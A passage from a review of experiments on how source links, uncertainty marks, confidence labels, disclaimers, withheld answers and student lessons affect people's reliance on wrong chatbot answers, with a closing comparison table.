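People who opened a link did better, but they still followed 63% of the wrong answers, even though the linked pages were genuine, relevant and mostly accurate. They also spent longer on the question (2.11 minutes against 1.08). Some may have skimmed the page, or opened one that didn't settle the question. People who open links may also be more careful in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clicking.

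In an earlier, smaller study, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT. One participant asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. The participant first accepted its answer, then looked at the sources, noticed the mistake and corrected it. But in 4 of the 30 cases in which people checked sources, their final answer still matched a wrong answer from ChatGPT.

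Links also make an answer look better to people who don't read them. When Theta's answers were wrong, the links usually led to accurate pages that didn't support them. Participants still rated these answers as better justified than wrong answers without links (3.90 against 2.81 out of 7, where there was no explanation). For right answers, links raised the rating from 2.58 to 4.45, so links added more than half as much to the rating of wrong answers as to that of right ones. One participant said, "If Theta supplied sources for its answers, I felt the answers were more credible". Biswas and Lin cite another experiment in which citations increased trust even when they supported the claim weakly.

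An invented court case is itself a citation, and the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* had plenty of sources, all in the proper form. Readers can expose a dead link with one click, but when a working link leads to a page that says something else, they have to find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim.

### Uncertainty marks on words, arguments and whole answers

A chatbot's answer usually contains several claims, and the model's uncertainty may vary between them. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether it helps to show which parts of an answer are uncertain. They gave 192 Americans, nearly all graduates, eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with answers from a small version of GPT-4o. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could open links in the answer or search Google in a panel beside it.

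A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty marks. The second group saw a red background behind individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability. The third saw the answer as a diagram, with a central claim connected to the arguments for and against it and an uncertainty score on each. The fourth saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer.

| What people saw | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
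|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 82.7% | 51.7% | 4.25 |
| Marks on words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 4.16 |
| Scores on connected arguments | 82.0% | 51.9% | 3.96 |
| One score for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 4.09 |

Marks on words significantly increased overall agreement with the AI, by about the same amount whether its answer was right or wrong. None of the displays significantly improved the accuracy of people's final answers or changed how long people took to answer.

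Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that marks on words reassure people about the rest of the text. If three words in a paragraph are red, a reader may assume the others have been checked. The colour is also a poor guide to truth, because it shows how predictable a word was. A model could give "doctor" and "physician" similar probabilities, though the choice makes no difference to the reader, and then give a wrong dose a probability close to 1. Some participants used the red words to decide what to check, while others described them as visual noise.

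The diagram left agreement unchanged but reduced checking. People who saw it opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without marks, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size, because the paper also reports link rates of 12% for right answers and 20% for wrong ones in the diagram group, which can't average to 32%. One participant in that group said there was no need to verify because the tool had summarised "all key information". People apparently treated the diagram as a check, although its scores came from the same model as the answer.

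In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?*, eight chatbot users interpreted a confidence score in several ways. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked, so "I wouldn't need to do that". Someone who reads "85%" that way will check the answer less.

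### Confidence labels and source icons

The main experiment in *When Should I Trust This?* was much larger, with 5,151 Americans, but it measured only impressions. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some screenshots had a confidence label or percentage, some had source icons, and some had neither. The researchers varied the labels independently of whether the answer was right.

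People who saw a confidence indicator rated answers marked as high confidence 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy on average, and those marked as low confidence 3.62. The gap between ratings of right and wrong answers was the same size, even though the labels were unrelated to whether an answer was right. One of the wrong answers gave a starting dose five times too high. Labels that usually matched accuracy would help a little, but a few words under an answer have only a small effect either way.

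Once the researchers told participants whether the answer had been right, the type of indicator no longer made a detectable difference to trust. People lost more trust when the chatbot had marked an answer as high confidence, so a company that adds confidence labels has good reason to make them cautious. The experiment can't show whether the indicators would have led anyone to check the answer, because participants saw screenshots and couldn't open the source icons.

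### Connecting each claim to its evidence

An ordinary link leaves the reader to find the relevant passage. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that splits a chatbot's answer and the source papers into separate claims and matches them for the reader. It shows which claims in the answer have no support and which claims in the papers the answer left out.

They tested it on 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. Each person edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words on plans for exploring Mars, one with PaperTrail and one with ordinary source links that opened the relevant passage. The researchers measured reliance by how much of the draft survived:

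$$\text{reliance} = 1 - \frac{\text{words added, deleted or replaced}}{\text{length of the longer version in words}}$$

A score of 1 means the person changed nothing. (The calculation ignores small words such as "the" and different endings of the same word.)

Participants trusted the language model less with PaperTrail (3.68 out of 7) than with ordinary links (4.22). They also found PaperTrail harder to use. But the average reliance score was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary links, so the lower trust didn't lead to more editing. Martin-Boyle and colleagues think people short of time kept the AI's text to avoid a tiring task.

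This is a useful warning against judging an interface by a trust questionnaire, but it doesn't show that the researchers left errors in the text. Correcting a false crew size changes one number and keeps the reliance score near 1, while rewriting the whole draft for style gives a low score and may leave the false number in place. The participants were also experts who had a tutorial and about 20 minutes for each draft. Most people who ask a chatbot a quick question would probably give a display like this much less attention.

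### Disclaimers and withheld answers

Many chatbots carry a standing notice that they can make mistakes. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared such a notice with two more elaborate features. Each of the 400 participants answered two logic questions from the American law-school admission test and estimated the number of objects in two pictures. They answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Good and bad advice were about equally common, and participants earned a small bonus for correct answers.

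One group saw the advice with no additions. A second saw it with a sentence at the end reminding them to verify the information. A third saw it with uncertain words in red or pink. A fourth saw the reasoning without the final answer, so they had to work out what the AI was recommending. The table covers the logic questions on which the advice differed from the person's first answer. The d′ values are calculated from the rates.

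| What people saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 66% | 56% | 0.3 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.7 |
| Marks on words | 52% | 38% | 0.4 |
| Answer withheld | 58% | 37% | 0.5 |

The disclaimer did best, which is surprising because it was the same under every answer and so gave no information about which ones were wrong. It could improve d′ only by making people read the advice more carefully, yet it added little or no time. The result may be partly luck. Each rate is based on roughly 90 answers, so the fall from 56% to 44% is about ten answers, and the disclaimer did not significantly improve people's judgment in the estimation task.

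Withholding the answer more reliably stopped people from following bad advice, but it also stopped them from using good advice. In the estimation task, where they had to finish the calculation themselves, the share who moved at all towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%, and the share who moved towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%. People also spent nearly twice as long on the advice in that task, relative to the time they took over their first answer. They found the advice less helpful with any of the three features than with none.

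Marking uncertain words made people more cautious in Bo's experiment but more likely to agree with the AI in the medical one. One possible explanation is that Bo's participants had already committed to an answer and may have seen a red word as a reason to keep it, while the medical participants had no recorded first answer and could look things up. But the experiments differed in other ways too. For now, designers can't predict whether colouring uncertain words will lead people to follow more wrong answers or fewer.

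According to the review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the features studied. In one experiment it describes, telling medical students that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how much they followed its diagnostic advice. In another, countermeasures that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by the falsehoods they read. Like the accuracy prompts used with news headlines, a general warning doesn't identify which claim is false.

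Specific warnings look more promising. In a study described in the review, Cabrera and colleagues told people where an AI system tended to fail. In three different kinds of task, participants became better at spotting its errors and relied on it more appropriately. A similar chatbot warning might read "This system often invents court cases". It would give lawyers a reason to check the citations without prompting them to check the rest of the answer. The review calls the evidence limited, and such warnings would need to be updated regularly as models change.

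### Making people think first

Withholding an answer is an example of *cognitive forcing*, which means designing an interface so that people have to think before they accept advice. Other versions require people to answer first or make them wait for the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested cognitive forcing on decisions about nutrition, before chatbots became common, and found that it could reduce overreliance. It also requires more effort from users.

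Laboratory experiments most commonly have people answer before they see the advice, but few compare this with showing the advice straight away. Everyone in Bo's experiment answered first, so it can't show what difference that made. Answering first probably helps people who have an answer to defend, but someone looking for a legal precedent could only write "I don't know", leaving them nothing to compare with an invented case. Similarly, a 30-second delay may help someone work out that the ball costs 5 cents, but it won't tell them whether West Ham ever played Maccabi Tel Aviv.

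For facts like these, a useful forced step would make people look outside the conversation, for instance by opening a source before they could copy the answer. None of the experiments here tested that.

### Lessons for school students

Training could help where a permanent notice doesn't, because a lesson has time to explain how and why chatbots go wrong. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French school. Students aged 13 to 15 learned how language models produce text and why fluent answers can be wrong, then practised judging answers and improving their questions. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers compared 76 students who had attended with 40 who hadn't.

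For half the problems, the researchers suggested a question that left out important details and usually produced a poor answer. Among students who used one of these questions, those who had attended the workshop asked a follow-up 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. The workshop attendees were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their final work scored modestly higher.

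The school assigned whole classes to groups by timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. Also, 27 students who attended the workshop missed the test. The workshop didn't teach students to verify facts against outside sources. A follow-up question can fix a vague answer but is a poor way to check whether an answer was invented.

In an earlier trial, however, Puppart and Aru (2025) found that a short lesson did not reduce students' reliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations. The two results are compatible, since a student can learn to ask better questions without learning to recognise a false answer.

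### Real conversations

Laboratory participants know they are being studied, and they often have links or a search box in front of them. In the real conversations that Biswas and Lin analysed, hardly any answers came with a source the user could inspect. People probably saw sources more often than this, because links can disappear from the record when users share or donate conversations. Among answers from the search-based chatbot Perplexity that appeared to cite something, 39.8% had no source left in the data. The records also end in October 2025, and chatbots that search the web may now show links more often.

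Biswas and Lin also compared answers that had a particular feature with otherwise similar answers that didn't. For each feature, they estimated the change in the ratio of users whose next message asked what the answer was based on, or disputed it, to users who carried on.

| Feature of the answer | Asked for grounds, relative to carrying on | Disputed the answer, relative to carrying on |
|---|---|---|
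| Expressed uncertainty | 10% higher | 4% higher |
| Suggested that the user verify it | 23% higher | 24% higher |
| Contained a web address | 73% higher | 86% higher |
| Declined part of the request | 83% higher | 109% higher |

Expressed uncertainty noticeably reduced agreement in the medical experiment, but here users were only slightly more likely to question an answer that expressed it. When they had requested technical help, they were slightly more likely to ask what such an answer was based on, but less likely to dispute it.

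Users questioned chatbots much more when web addresses were present, whereas in the Theta experiment links made people less interested in asking anything further. Perhaps some users opened the page, found a discrepancy and came back to complain. But chatbots may also supply links mainly when a topic is contentious or a user has already asked for proof, in which case the links wouldn't be causing the questions. The data can't separate these explanations because the links weren't randomly assigned.

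The features of an answer barely predicted whether the user would question it. A model using only those features had an AUC of 0.551, where 0.5 is chance. A model using the topic, the purpose of the request and the position in the conversation did slightly better, at 0.592. Differences between conversations accounted for about a fifth of the variation in questioning. This agrees with the experiments in which checking depended mainly on the person and whether the tone was warm or neutral made no detectable difference.

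Biswas and Lin's records don't show whether anyone opened a source, so the best figures on clicking come from laboratories. People opened a link for about a quarter of the answers in the Theta experiment and more than half in the medical experiment without marks. The medical participants had more serious questions, and the researchers had placed the checking tools prominently. Someone who wants a quick answer on a phone could easily click less than either group, while someone worried about a real illness could click more.

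*When Should I Trust This?* also reports a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users. Almost 95% said they verified answers at least sometimes, but only 14 people said they always did. When asked why they checked, 52.2% chose wanting to be sure before sharing the information with others. This is encouraging because it means many people see sharing as a reason for extra care. But people tend to describe their habits generously, and someone who checks one answer in ten before repeating it could honestly have chosen that option.

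People may not look at a correct source even when it is nearby. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case described in the review of organisations' chatbots, the airline's chatbot gave misleading information while the correct information was elsewhere on the same website. The tribunal held the airline responsible and rejected its argument that the chatbot was a separate entity.

Repetition is the other reason to expect smaller effects outside the laboratory. Bo's participants saw the disclaimer on four questions in about ten minutes, while a regular user might see it thousands of times. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people may learn to ignore it, as hospital staff do with frequent false alarms. Repetition should weaken the effect of links less, because they remain useful on the rare occasion when somebody wants to check.

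### The features side by side

Percentages in the table show the change from the version without the feature. The experiments used different questions, so the percentages are not directly comparable between rows.

| Feature | Wrong answers followed | Right answers followed | Checking | Time and other costs | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 78% → 83% | 67% → 78% | Far fewer follow-up questions wanted | Little extra time | Good: a large experiment, in line with earlier ones |
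| Source links, no explanation | 78% → 68% | 67% → 73% | Opened for about a quarter of answers | 11 to 30 seconds per question; unread links add credibility | Fairly good, but the linked pages were mostly accurate |
| Visible contradiction in an explanation | 83% → 70% | Not tested | No clear effect on opening links | No clear effect on time | Weak: three unplanned cases |
| Marks on words | 52% → 57% in one experiment, 56% → 38% in another | 83% → 89%, 66% → 52% | No clear change | Slower in one experiment; advice seemed less helpful | Conflicting |
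| Scores on connected arguments | No change | No change | Fewer links opened and fewer searches | Lower confidence in own answer | One experiment with inconsistent click figures |
| One score for the answer | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | Lower confidence in own answer | One experiment |
| General disclaimer | 56% → 44% on logic questions | 66% → 71% | Not measured | Almost none | Weak: one borderline success, little effect elsewhere |
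| Answer withheld | 56% → 37% on logic questions | 66% → 58% | Not measured | Up to twice the time on the advice | Moderate for caution, weak for better judgment |
| Confidence labels and source icons | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Bigger loss of trust when a confident answer proves wrong | Large experiment, but on impressions only |
| Claims matched to evidence | Not measured; as much AI text kept | Not measured | No clear change in clicks | Harder to use | Weak: 26 experts |
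| Two-hour lesson | Not measured | Not measured | More follow-up questions to the chatbot | Two hours of class time | Weak: classes not randomised, tested after two days |
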